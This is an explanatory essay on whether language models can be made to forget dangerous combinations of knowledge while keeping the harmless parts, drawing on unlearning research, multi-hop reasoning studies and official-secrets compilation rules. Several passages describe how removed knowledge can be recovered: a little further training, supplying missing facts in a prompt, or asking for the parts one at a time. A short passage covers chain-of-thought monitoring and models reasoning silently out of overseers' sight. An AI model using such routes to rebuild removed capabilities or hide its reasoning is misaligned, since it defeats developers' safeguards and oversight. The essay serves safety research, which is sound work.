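# Removing Dangerous Combinations of Knowledge from AI Models While Keeping the Harmless Parts

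## What makes a combination dangerous when its parts are not?

Anyone can buy household bleach and ammonia-based cleaners, and either one is a good way to clean a bathroom when used alone. The Washington State Department of Health's *Dangers of Mixing Bleach with Cleaners* explains that mixing them produces chloramines, toxic gases that cause coughing, chest pain and shortness of breath. The University of Delaware notes that any bleach label warns against mixing the product with ammonia or acids.

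Knowledge can behave in the same way. A large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from an enormous body of existing text, contains a lot of knowledge about chemistry, biology and computer security. Most of this is textbook material, but some of it becomes hazardous only when someone combines two or more pieces. Developers would like to prevent those combinations while keeping the textbook knowledge. Their main tools are unlearning, data filtering and refusal training, but it is far from clear that any of these can target only the combinations.

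A *combination* here means two or more facts, skills or concepts that become hazardous when joined. A *part* is one of these, harmless and useful on its own. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a paper on models that take in pictures as well as text, builds nearly the same definition into its training data. A "teacher" model is given a picture and tries to write a question that looks entirely ordinary without the picture but becomes harmful alongside it. Most pictures are innocent, and the teacher is told to write nothing for those.

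Knowing about a dangerous combination can also protect people, as the warning "Do not mix bleach with ammonia" does. The Alabama Department of Public Health's *Don't Mix Household Chemicals* (2025) describes people who add lemon juice to bleach to make the kitchen floor smell of citrus. They get hurt because they don't know about the hazard, and a model without that knowledge would give them worse advice. Removing a combination makes sense only where the main worry is a person who wants the harmful result. Even then, the model has to keep enough knowledge to warn everyone else.

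### Three situations that look alike

Research on this subject often runs together three situations that call for different remedies.

In the simplest case, two facts together imply a third. If a train leaves Leeds at 9:05 and takes two hours and ten minutes to reach London, anyone who knows both facts can work out that it arrives at 11:15. Deleting the arrival time achieves very little while the other two facts remain. Hiding it also requires removing the departure time or the journey length, or preventing the reader from adding them.

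Skills can combine into a capability more loosely. A person who reads French and knows how to cook can make dinner from an untranslated French cookbook. No sentence records that ability, so there is no single statement to remove. The ability also comes in degrees, since someone with poor French and fair cooking skills might not get the dinner right, and it may need practice that neither skill supplies. It is therefore hard to tell whether the capability is gone or only less reliable.

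A single concept can also be harmful in some contexts only. The name of the murderer in a detective novel is welcome at a book club that has finished the book, but not to someone on page 40. The harm depends on the situation of the person asking, which a model can often only guess at. Such concepts are usually called *dual-use*, meaning usable for both benefit and harm. A dual-use item need not be a combination, and calling this one a combination stretches the term, since the second part is a circumstance that may never have been inside the model. Deleting the murderer's name would prevent the spoiler, but would also keep the model from discussing the ending with the book club.

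### How knowledge gets into a model, and where developers can intervene

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in *pretraining*, which adjusts its weights, a very large set of numbers, to improve its predictions of text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then changes the weights slightly to reduce the *loss*, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Predicting well over trillions of tokens requires learning grammar, facts and some reasoning. The model has no table of facts, and the same weights serve many pieces of knowledge at once, so removing one piece tends to disturb related ones. Models can also, to some extent, combine facts from separate documents.

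*Data filtering* leaves chosen material out of the training data. The developer typically runs a keyword list or an automatic classifier over the documents and drops those it flags. If the filter works, the knowledge never enters the model and doesn't have to be suppressed later. But filtering works document by document, so it can remove a hazardous conclusion only if some document states it. If the parts appear in separate harmless articles and no document combines them, the filter can only remove those harmless articles.

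*Unlearning* starts from a model that has already learned. It changes the weights so that the model no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. The developer prepares a *forget set*, examples of what the method should remove, and a *retain set*, examples of what it should preserve. One simple version then goes on training the model to make the following quantity small:

*L*(retain set) − *λ* × *L*(forget set)

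*L* is the prediction loss from pretraining, and *λ* sets how strongly training pushes the model to forget. Because of the minus sign, training rewards the model for predicting the forget set badly. The loss can grow without limit, so the reward can too, and pushing for too long produces a model that does everything badly. Removing a combination is harder still, because the forget set and the retain set share most of their vocabulary. Depending on the method, the knowledge may have left the weights or may only have stopped reaching the output, and it is often unclear which. Researchers test this by training the model a little further and measuring how quickly the knowledge returns.

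*Refusal training* also comes after pretraining, usually in the same stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The developer shows the model requests paired with the replies it should give, some of them polite refusals, or rewards it for declining the right requests. This changes the weights too, but the aim is to change behaviour, and the knowledge stays in the model. That is a serious disadvantage if anyone can download and alter the weights. But refusal training has an advantage for dangerous combinations because it takes effect when a request arrives, which is when the parts come together.

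### What would count as success

Two questions decide whether an intervention has worked. Can the model still produce the combination, and can it still use the parts?

| | Parts kept | Parts lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Combination gone** | Precise removal, the goal | General damage: the hazard has gone and useful knowledge has gone with it |
| **Combination kept** | No effect | Damage without protection |

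The case in the bottom right-hand cell is possible because a model may have memorised "arrives 11:15" directly from a printed timetable. A clumsy method could then remove the departure time but leave the arrival time.

Many evaluations rely on a test of the hazard alone, which cannot distinguish a model that has lost only the ability to combine the parts from one that has lost a part itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that answering a question about the combination takes three steps: recalling part A, recalling part B and joining them. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the model answers correctly about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). If one developer impairs only the joining, so that it succeeds one time in ten, the score falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%. If another developer instead reduces recall of part A to one time in ten, the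 score is also about 8%, even though this model has lost most of its knowledge of a harmless piece of chemistry.

Separate questions about A and B would expose the second developer. They would not detect a model that had lost the general ability to combine knowledge, because it would pass on A and on B and fail on the combination, just as a precisely edited model does. Detecting that loss requires harmless questions that combine A with other knowledge, and others that do the same with B. Refusals complicate testing further, because a model that declines to answer also scores near zero on the hazard while keeping all its knowledge.

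The training data in *Compositional Unalignment* partly provide this kind of control. Each picture that passes the checks yields two examples. The first pairs the picture with the question that makes it harmful, and the right reply is a refusal. The second pairs the same picture with a harmless question and a helpful answer, so that the model does not learn to refuse the picture itself. Neither example pairs the ordinary-looking question from the first with an innocent picture, which would be needed to keep the model from learning to refuse that question.

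### An older version of the problem, in the rules on official secrets

Governments had to deal with dangerous combinations long before language models. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets out how the United States classifies national security information. Section 1.7(e) allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the whole reveals "an additional association or relationship" that the individual items do not already reveal. The association must also meet the order's standards for classification, which include a reasonable expectation that disclosing it would damage national security. This rule comes very close to the definition of a combination.

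Under the implementing regulation, in eCFR's *Identification and Markings*, a document can carry a classified marking on its cover even when every paragraph is marked "(U)" for unclassified, because the paragraphs are classified only in combination. The document must then include clear instructions on when the portions amount to a classified compilation and when they do not.

The rule is older than the 2009 order, since the Federation of American Scientists quotes the same wording from an earlier one, Executive Order 13292. It also remains in force. The regulation still contained it in August 2026. That month, in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), published by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the system, ISOO's director named Executive Order 13526 as the source of the classification rules.

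Some classification professionals object to classifying compilations of unclassified items. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a book chapter that began as a 1992 article in a trade periodical, argues that if the items are publicly available, an adversary can make the same compilation, so classifying the government's copy protects nothing. The chapter appeals to what it calls the keystone principle, a US Department of Energy rule against dividing classified information so finely that every component is unclassified. For example, if a secret photograph is cut into jigsaw pieces, at least one piece must stay secret. When a compilation does reveal something new, the chapter attributes this to an earlier classification mistake and recommends classifying one of the items.

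That answer would be unwelcome for AI models, because it implies that protecting a combination always means giving up one of its parts. But one argument for it is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that damage adds up item by item. The chapter argues that releasing an unclassified item does no damage by definition, so releasing any number of them does none either. Bleach and ammonia show that damage doesn't have to add up this way. The chapter leaves room for this by treating "associations" between items as a separate topic and accepting that officials may classify them. The practical objection still holds, because anyone who can get all the parts and knows how to join them doesn't need the compilation.

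How much the compiler does to connect the facts also matters. The chapter contrasts a list that a clerk could assemble, such as the road distances between all the cities in a state, with a technical handbook whose editors used expert judgement to select reliable values. Only the editors have added anything that might deserve its own protection. A language model that selects the three relevant facts from millions and draws the conclusion is surely closer to the editors than to the clerk.

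Harmless items can also become dangerous in quantity. The chapter discusses a hypothetical from a 1982 article in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. It leaves open whether a list of 23 silos, or of 499, would be classified. A developer deciding how many harmless documents on one subject make a hazardous collection would face the same question.

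American courts faced this problem in *Taylor v. Department of the Army*, which the chapter recounts. A newspaper reporter asked for the resource ratings of all 168 of the Army's major combat units. An Army regulation plainly stated that the ratings for a single unit were unclassified, but the Army refused. It read the regulation as covering only the raw data behind the ratings and considered the ratings themselves classified. In court it also argued that the full set was a compilation, which it could classify even if the single ratings were unclassified. A district court ordered the release, partly because different people could ask for the ratings one unit at a time. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt early and stopped it. The district court's objection applies equally to a model that refuses a whole question but answers each of its parts. In 1982 an appeals court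 sided with the Army and accepted the compilation argument. On the chapter's reading, though, the decision rested mostly on generals' sworn statements that the Army had always considered the ratings classified, and on the Army's having changed its regulation, immediately after first refusing the reporter, to make a single unit's ratings Confidential.

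## How well do language models join facts they learned separately?

A reporter who got the Army's ratings one unit at a time would still have had to put them together. A language model already has its facts, but how well it can join them is an open question. Deleting the London train's arrival time and keeping the harmless parts is enough if the model joins facts poorly, but a model that does it well may work out the arrival time from those parts when someone asks.

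Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that after a developer has unlearned particular chemical syntheses or cybersecurity knowledge, a model may rebuild the capability by recombining harmless knowledge that it kept. They say a capability comes from many pieces of knowledge interacting, often across fields, so there may be no single piece to remove. They also suggest that a model that has lost weapons-related knowledge might develop new routes to the same capability that are harder to detect.

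The paper surveys open problems and contains no experiment on recombination. It cites related evidence that unlearned knowledge often returns after a little further training, sometimes even on harmless, unrelated text. But knowledge that returns so easily was probably still in the weights rather than rebuilt from other facts. Barez and colleagues call the limitation "evident", but in their example they write only that models "may" reconstruct what they lost. The claim is a sensible conjecture, and how seriously to take it depends on how well models join facts, which other researchers have measured.

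### Silently, in writing, or with help from outside

Answering the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" requires two facts: John Lennon performed the song, and his spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call each lookup a *hop*. They call Lennon the *bridge* because the answer depends on him but the question doesn't name him.

A model can try to do this without writing out the intermediate step. It chooses each token by running the text once through a stack of layers, a process called a *forward pass*. To answer "Yoko Ono" straight away, the model has to retrieve Lennon in one layer and his wife in a later one. If the weights store the marriage only in a layer the computation has already passed, the model can't go back to retrieve it.

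The model can also write "The performer was John Lennon" before it answers. This written reasoning is called *chain of thought*. Once the bridge is written down, the model reads it like any other text, so the second hop becomes an ordinary question about Lennon. Developers now train *reasoning models* to write at length in this way before answering.

A model can also combine a fact it learned in training with one from the user's prompt or from a document that a search tool finds.

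A model that is very bad at joining facts without writing out the intermediate steps can be very good at it when it writes them out, so an experiment's results can depend heavily on whether the model was allowed to do so.

### A fact scattered over thousands of examples

Silent joining is a particular worry for data filtering because the documents a filter keeps may still contain hints about a fact it removed. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model could put such hints together, using cities as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge.

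The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Each example gave the distance or direction between a known city and a place with a code name such as "City 50337". The five code names stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and each had 5,045 examples. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the coded place, so that no single example revealed much about its location, and the researchers added noise to the distances.

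A person with a map could identify City 50337 as Paris by drawing a circle for each distance and finding where the circles cross. The model saw the distances in separate examples and was never trained to identify the city. When the researchers later asked it to, with none of the examples in the prompt and no written reasoning, it named the right city 56% of the time on average. A model that hadn't trained on the examples essentially failed at this task, even with up to 200 of them in its prompt. The trained model had probably combined the distances in its weights during training.

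GPT-3.5 also learned to write correct definitions for most of 19 simple functions, such as *x* + 14, from only their inputs and outputs. In another task, the models saw single coin flips and had to work out how biased the coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models' direct answers were not very accurate, but the probabilities they assigned identified the right coin for 22 of 24 fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 and all 8 copies of GPT-4. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers tried both.

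These tests were easier than piecing together a real hazard, however, because each model trained on one narrow puzzle with thousands of clean, relevant examples, whereas hints about a real hazard would be scattered among trillions of irrelevant tokens. GPT-3.5 was also weak at combining two things it had inferred, and beat the baseline by only 6% when it had to apply one learned function to the result of another. The researchers thought that models of the time were unlikely to manage this kind of inference where safety was at stake.

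Work since 2024 has extended the list of things models can infer. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to choose the risky option and could then, in some circumstances, describe themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models used facts from earlier training to make sense of behaviour in later examples. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied five models and found that the mechanism that produces correct inferences from new facts also produces false ones when it links concepts that have no causal connection. A model could therefore infer a wrong version of a deleted conclusion, and the person asking might have no way to tell.

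### Two facts and no room to write

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) has the cleanest test of silent two-hop questions. The researchers used invented facts because a model may have memorised the link between real ones, such as *Imagine* and Yoko Ono, which often appear in the same article. They wrote 693 chains like "Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the chains, the models trained on both the single facts and the two-hop question with its answer, so that they had a chance to learn the skill. For the other 243, the models trained only on the single facts, and the researchers tested them on the two-hop questions.

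Four models, including GPT-4o, learned the single facts. They did well on the new two-hop questions when they wrote out their reasoning, but no better than chance when they didn't. The researchers tried two fixes on one of the four, Meta's Llama 3 8B, and neither helped. One forced the first fact of each chain into earlier layers and the second into later ones. The other trained the model to represent the bridge internally. The researchers first published the work as *The Two-Hop Curse*, and others still use the name.

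The milder revised title is justified, because Llama 3 8B could sometimes join the invented facts silently when both had appeared in the same training document or when both were in the prompt. It could also sometimes join an invented fact to a real one. For example, the researchers taught it that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered roughly 20% of these two-hop questions. Perfect joining would have given a score near 64% (0.99 × 0.65), about three times as high. Even so, a safeguard that relied on the model failing to join such facts would be a poor one, because it would fail about one time in five.

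Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, argues that invented facts are much harder to join because of how fine-tuning stores them. Shi fine-tuned three models with seven or eight billion parameters on invented facts, such as that a certain person was now a citizen of Japan. The models could repeat the new facts 97–100% of the time. But when asked to name the head of state of that person's country without writing out their reasoning, they answered only about 30% of such questions correctly. The same models scored 51–55% on matching questions about facts from their original training.

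In a quarter to a half of their mistakes, the fine-tuned models answered with the new fact ("Japan"). Fine-tuning had taught them to output the word, but the layers that look up a head of state were still using a representation closer to the old country. When Shi inserted the model's own internal representation of the new country at the right point, the second hop largely recovered, which means the model could already join the facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly finds that silent joining always fails when the second hop departs from the pattern of the training data, because the upper layers have mostly learned to turn the bridge into an output rather than reason with it.

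Experiments with newly inserted facts underestimate how well models join facts learned in pretraining. This matters for unlearning because models learn textbook chemistry in pretraining.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a much stricter limit. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some people, the training text also contained statements joining two facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. The rest appeared only in plain biographies. After further training on two-hop questions, the best mixture of training text gave 76% accuracy on new questions about people with joined statements. For the rest, accuracy stayed at 1–2% under every mixture, even when one model correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions about them.

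If that held for large models, they would be fairly unlikely to silently join facts whose combination no document spells out. The models tested here had at most 774 million parameters, though, which is tiny by current standards. Karmim and colleagues argue that size isn't the issue, but they leave open whether related facts that naturally appear together in long documents could have the same effect as joined statements.

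Their result is also hard to reconcile with the 20% that Balesni and colleagues measured for fictional people, who had never appeared in a joined statement either. A likely explanation, which neither team tested, is that one bridge was more familiar than the other. The bridge in the biographies was another invented person, whereas Scala appears in many contexts in ordinary text. If familiar bridges make facts easier to join, then facts about real hazards would be among the easier ones, because the bridges are common chemicals and software, which are as familiar as anything a model has learned.

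Results on real facts fit this explanation. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models still joined the facts without writing out the intermediate step 80% of the time when the bridge was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. An overall score would have hidden this difference, and nobody knows where in this range the bridges in a hazardous combination would fall.

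Longer chains of facts are even harder for models to join. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models on chains of two, three and four hops. The amount of training data the models needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly.

Larger models have nonetheless kept improving. By 2026 the strongest could answer many two-hop questions about real facts, and some longer ones, without writing out their reasoning. The broadest measurement is Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which covers 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks. The researchers blocked written reasoning and rated questions by how long a person takes to solve them. GPT-5.5 correctly answered about half of the questions that take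 a person roughly three minutes, and the question length at which models get half right has doubled about once a year since 2019. The benchmarks include mathematics, coding and other subjects, so the results don't measure only how well models join facts. Still, the improvement makes the failures of 2024 a poor guide to what a current model can do without written reasoning.

### With written reasoning, most of the difficulty goes away

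The limits above apply only when a model has to answer immediately, which most people who use capable models don't require. The models that scored at chance in the experiment with Russ and Hay answered the same kind of question well when they could name the intermediate person first, as in "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing". A model can therefore pass an unlearning test that requires immediate answers and still join the facts in ordinary use.

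The model's written reasoning needs checking as well as its answer. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that after unlearning, the model's reasoning still contained relevant or sensitive information for 19.7% of test samples, although the final answer appeared forgotten. This is evidence that information leaked, but not necessarily that the model joined separate facts, since it may only have been repeating what it still stored. But a leaked intermediate fact can be almost as useful as a leaked conclusion, because the reader can work out the last step.

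One advantage of written reasoning is that developers can monitor it. A program could detect when a model is starting to combine facts dangerously and stop it before it finishes. Balesni and colleagues studied two-hop questions partly because models that had to write out their reasoning to join even two facts could hardly do anything complicated in secret. This protection weakens as models get better at joining facts without writing out the steps, and Redwood Research recommends that AI companies track this ability.

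### When the missing fact is in the prompt

Unlearning removes knowledge from a model, but a user can supply that knowledge again in a prompt. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with animals. Suppose a model understands a cat as something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a big, striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. Even if the developer removes "tiger" perfectly, "big" and "striped" have to stay because the model needs them for zebras. A user can then explain in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again.

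The argument applies equally to a model whose training data never contained the word. Neither better unlearning nor data filtering solves the problem, since a document in the prompt can supply what the filter removed. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will also have to filter prompts and replies, but doubt that such filters can be complete.

One objection is that a user who can define a tiger already has the combination, so the model adds only what follows from it, which is sometimes very little. This objection is weaker when the user supplies one part and the model supplies the others, or when a search tool fetches the definition so the user never needs to know it.

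*UnUnlearning* is a conceptual paper without experiments. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) later ran a relevant test in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, but they had the opposite concern, that a model might be unable to use harmless information in a prompt after unlearning it. For example, a company may have to erase personal records from a model, but their owner may still want to paste them into a prompt. The researchers applied six unlearning methods to two models that had learned facts about invented authors, then asked the models about the forgotten authors with the answer included in the prompt.

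After unlearning, the models often couldn't use the removed knowledge even when the prompt supplied it. On the smaller model, Gemma-2B-IT, scores fell by between 15.5% and 100%, depending on the method. On Qwen3-8B, five of the six methods lowered scores by between 13.4% and 100%. After one of the methods, Gemma responded to a question about an author's Kuwaiti background by repeating the syllable "den", although the correct answer was in the prompt. So unlearning can block knowledge that returns through the prompt, which would not be expected from the tiger argument alone, but it does this by damaging the model's ability to read about the subject.

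Peng and colleagues then repaired the damage by adding a third term to the usual objective, so that training makes this quantity small:

*L*(retain set) − *λ* × *L*(forget set) + *μ* × *D*

*D* measures how much the model's answers differ from the original model's when the forgotten fact is in the prompt, and *μ* is the weight given to *D*. With the fact in the prompt, average scores rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen, out of 1. Recall without the fact in the prompt changed by only two or three percentage points.

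A model that has forgotten a fact can evidently still use it when the prompt supplies it. This is welcome for a customer's records, but for a dangerous combination it means a model can pass every test of forgetting and still work normally once it gets the missing piece. The test that showed this was easy, however, because the prompt contained the whole answer and the model only had to read it, without joining it to other facts.

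Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that models tend to guess at random when they must join two facts in a prompt that also contains distracting ones. Training may overcome this, because a three-layer model that they trained on the task also guessed for a long time but then suddenly reached 100% accuracy.

### What better joining means for removal

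Deleting only the conclusion works best when the model must answer immediately, has rarely seen the supporting facts combined, and has no documents to consult. People seldom use models this way now. To stop users from recovering the conclusion, a developer must either remove enough supporting facts that it no longer follows from what remains, which researchers call deep unlearning, or intervene when a user asks for it.

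Tests of unlearning also need to improve. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes checks for whether a removed fact can still be inferred from facts that remain. For example, "*p* implies *r*" follows from "*p* implies *q*" and "*q* implies *r*." A demanding test would also let the model write out its reasoning and use facts from pretraining, and would sometimes supply one of the needed facts in the prompt.

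Still, none of these experiments involves a model assembling a practical hazard from harmless parts, and the tasks they use are considerably different. A two-hop question, such as one about "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*", specifies which facts to join. Someone trying to rebuild a deleted capability must first find the few facts that matter among millions. *Connecting the Dots* comes closer to that situation, but the researchers had already gathered the relevant examples.

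Real projects also have many more than two steps. In a hypothetical example, a model that gets each of 20 independent steps right 95% of the time would get all of them right only about 36% of the time (0.95^20), unless something catches its mistakes.

In the laboratory sciences, a model that is better at joining facts helps a person only where they lack knowledge. Even flawless reasoning produces only text, which can't give them practical skill, materials or equipment. This limitation is smaller in software, because a model with the right tools can run the code it writes, see where it fails and try again.

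## What has to be forgotten so that a fact cannot be worked out again?

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model from which the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano has been deleted. The model may still retain the facts that Mount Fuji has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. The deleted fact still follows from these two, as the London train's arrival time did from two others.

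Call the summit crater A, the origin of craters B and the conclusion C. If A and B imply C, and the model can draw inferences, a developer who wants to remove C permanently seems to have three options: delete A or B as well, destroy the model's ability to draw inferences, or keep all of that and stop the model from combining A and B. Only the third option would remove the combination and keep its parts.

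This argument covers only changes to what the model knows and can do, not refusals or filters that act when someone asks. It also assumes that the model will combine A and B whenever it knows both. That assumption is fair when the model writes out its reasoning, but often poor when it has to answer immediately. Within those limits, it's hard to think of a fourth option.

### Destroying inference altogether

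No developer would choose to remove a model's ability to draw inferences, because a model without it is useful for almost nothing. Unlearning could still damage reasoning by accident while removing facts, but it usually doesn't. Wei and colleagues ran five unlearning methods in 20 configurations on each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Scores on a set of difficult reasoning tasks stayed within about 0.015 of their starting values (0.567 and 0.581).

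### Blocking one inference

The argument against blocking a single inference is that neural networks tend to learn simple functions. "Join any two facts that fit together" is a fairly simple rule. Adding an exception for particular facts makes it more complicated, so training will probably produce something simpler than the developer wanted. The model might learn a narrow exception that fails when someone rewords the question or trains the model a little further, or a broad one that damages its reasoning about many other subjects.

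That is a reason to expect trouble, but it is far from a proof. Language models often learn exceptions to general rules, such as writing "went" instead of "goed". But "went" appears in the same form millions of times, while an inference has no fixed form. The exception has to hold whether people ask for C directly, ask for it backwards, or ask a longer question that needs C as an intermediate step.

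Unlearning often fails this kind of test even for single facts. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) compared 13 methods in *Erasing Without Remembering* and found that they typically erase the exact wording they trained on but leave paraphrases and closely related facts intact. A model that has properly forgotten who Prince Charles's son is, for example, should also be unable to name Prince William's father or give the son's birthday.

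How well unlearning works also depends on the kind of reasoning a question requires. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* measures how much of a model's original accuracy disappears on six patterns of reasoning. One method, applied to Llama 3.1 8B, removed 63.5% of the accuracy on questions that chain two facts together, but only 27.6% on questions that reason backwards from a consequence that did not occur. Another method removed 80.6% on questions about what two conditions have in common, while accuracy on questions that apply a general rule to a particular case rose by 26%. An exception that stops a model from working out a fact through one pattern may therefore not stop it through another. In a reasoning model, the exception would also have to hold in the written reasoning, which *REDaCT* (2026) includes in its definition of unlearning.

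*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) comes closer to blocking one inference. Its method lowers the probability of the target answer while training the model to keep its original answers on ten closely related facts. It never trains on multi-hop questions, yet on Llama 3 8B the forgetting score for those questions rose from 0.112 to a perfect 1.000 without the model refusing to answer. The score for retained facts fell only from 0.728 to 0.698.

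The test can't show whether the supporting facts survived, though these numbers look like what a developer would want. Dahal and colleagues chose retained facts more than three hops away from the target so that none could help anyone reconstruct it, which leaves the supporting facts out of the score. The multi-hop score can't show whether they survived either, because it rises both when a supporting fact is lost and when the inference is blocked. Dahal and colleagues also concede that their method prioritises erasing the target over preserving its neighbours when the two aren't well separated.

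So the block is still unproven for language models, though not refuted. Researchers have erased a pairing from image models without erasing either of its parts, which suggests the idea isn't hopeless. But even a perfect block would leave A and B in the model, so it would protect only against people who lack the expertise to combine them themselves.

### Deleting a supporting fact

The remaining option is to deliberately remove a harmless part of the knowledge. This would at least seem certain to work, since the model should not be able to work out a fact when a step in the reasoning is missing.

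In *Breaking Chains*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could still answer questions such as "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?" after unlearning one of the facts needed to answer them, such as who the CEO is. On Llama 3.1 8B, the right answer was still recoverable for 90.0% of these questions, compared with 98.1% before unlearning.

Part of the explanation is that the same model could still produce 66.8% of the single facts it was supposed to have forgotten. This can't be the full explanation, because the joined questions survived more often than the facts they depended on. The gap was wider on a smaller model, Phi-3.5 Mini, which kept 36.6% of the single facts but answered 88.5% of the joined questions. Perhaps the models had learned some joined answers directly, or could guess them. Either way, deleting one fact doesn't guarantee that the model loses the conclusion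 that depends on it. Larger forget sets did lower scores on the joined questions, but also on questions that should have survived.

Choi and colleagues responded with a system built around the model that splits a question into smaller ones, has the original model answer each, and declines to reply if the unlearned model shows high uncertainty about any of the answers. They left open how far along a chain of facts unlearning should reach, noting that facts are so interconnected that a strict rule could remove a great deal of knowledge.

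### An exact definition

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give that question a precise form. They write each fact as a *triple* of a subject, a relation and an object. "Camila's child is Wyatt" becomes (Camila, child, Wyatt). A *rule* states which facts imply which others, for example:

(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

If Z is X's husband and Y's father, then Y is X's child. The rule ignores stepmothers, which is acceptable because the family is invented.

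Let *K* be the set of facts the model knows before unlearning and *R* the set of rules. The *deductive closure*, Ω(*K*, *R*), is the smallest set that contains *K* and to which the rules can add nothing new. It holds everything that anyone could work out from *K* by applying the rules as many times as they like. Now let *U* be the facts that an unlearning method removes. The method *deeply unlearns* a target fact *k* if

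*k* is not in Ω(*K* − *U*, *R*),

where *K* − *U* means the facts in *K* that are not in *U*. If the method removes *k* but *k* still follows from the rest, Wu and colleagues call the unlearning *superficial*.

Deleting everything would satisfy this definition, so they add a second one. A *minimal deep unlearning set* deeply unlearns *k* with no unnecessary deletions, and restoring any one of the deleted facts would make *k* deducible again.

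A small family shows how this works. Suppose a model knows the target, "Camila's child is Wyatt", and four other facts:

- Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- Camila's husband is Xavier.
- Nora's mother is Camila.
- Wyatt's sister is Nora.

The father and husband facts imply the target through the rule above. The mother and sister facts imply it separately, because Wyatt's sister is Camila's daughter (the rules ignore half-sisters as well). Forgetting the target therefore requires deleting the target itself, either the father or the husband fact, and either the mother or the sister fact. Choosing one fact from each pair gives 2 × 2 = 4 minimal sets, each of which includes two of the four harmless facts.

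With *n* separate pairs, every minimal set has *n* + 1 facts, and there are 2ⁿ such sets. More deletions are needed if a supporting fact itself follows from others. If the model also knows that Xavier's child is Wyatt, and a rule can turn that into "Wyatt's father is Xavier", then deleting the fact about Wyatt's father means deleting the fact about Xavier's child too. Wu and colleagues report that forgetting a single fact in their data can require more than ten deletions.

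Pairs can also share a fact. Take a model that knows the target and these three facts:

- Wyatt's sister is Nora.
- Nora's mother is Camila.
- Camila's child is Nora.

The mother and child facts describe the same relationship from opposite ends, and either one implies the target when combined with the sister fact. Deleting just two facts, the target and the sister fact, is therefore enough. A developer could instead delete the target, the mother fact and the child fact. This larger set is also minimal, because restoring any one of its facts brings the target back, so a minimal set need not be the smallest. The smallest set is not always the best either, since the sister fact might be the one that people most often need.

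### Two scores, and what they leave out

Wu and colleagues grade an unlearning method on how much of a minimal set it removed and how much of everything else it kept. If *M* is a minimal set and |*M*| is the number of facts in it, then

recall = |*U* ∩ *M*| / |*M*|

accuracy = |(*K* − *M*) − *U*| / |*K* − *M*|

where *U* ∩ *M* means the facts that are in both *U* and *M*. Because there can be many minimal sets, the method gets the benefit of the doubt, and the scores use whichever *M* gives the highest recall.

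In the first family, a method that removed only the target and the father fact would have a recall of 2/3, because it made two of the three necessary deletions. Its accuracy would be 1, because it kept both facts outside the minimal set. A method that removed all five facts would have a recall of 1 and an accuracy of 0.

Even with a recall of 2/3, the target still follows from the mother and sister facts. The same is true of every recall below 1, because any set of deletions that blocks every deduction must contain a complete minimal set, which would make its recall exactly 1. A recall below 1 therefore shows how far a method has got, but the fact is still not safe.

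Accuracy covers only the facts outside *M*, so it doesn't count the loss of harmless facts that a developer removes on purpose. This omission matters more for dangerous combinations. A method with perfect scores on both measures would still have removed two of the four harmless facts in the first family.

### A test on a hundred invented people

Wu and colleagues tested this on 100 fictitious people across four generations. Their data contain 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs) and 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. They considered a real database but found it too incomplete. It sometimes recorded that country A borders country B but not that B borders A.

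They trained four models, with between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, until the models had memorised all 700 facts. They then tried to make each model forget one fact at a time, using 55 target facts, five for each of 11 kinds of relationship. They compared four methods:

- *Gradient ascent* trains the model to predict the target badly.
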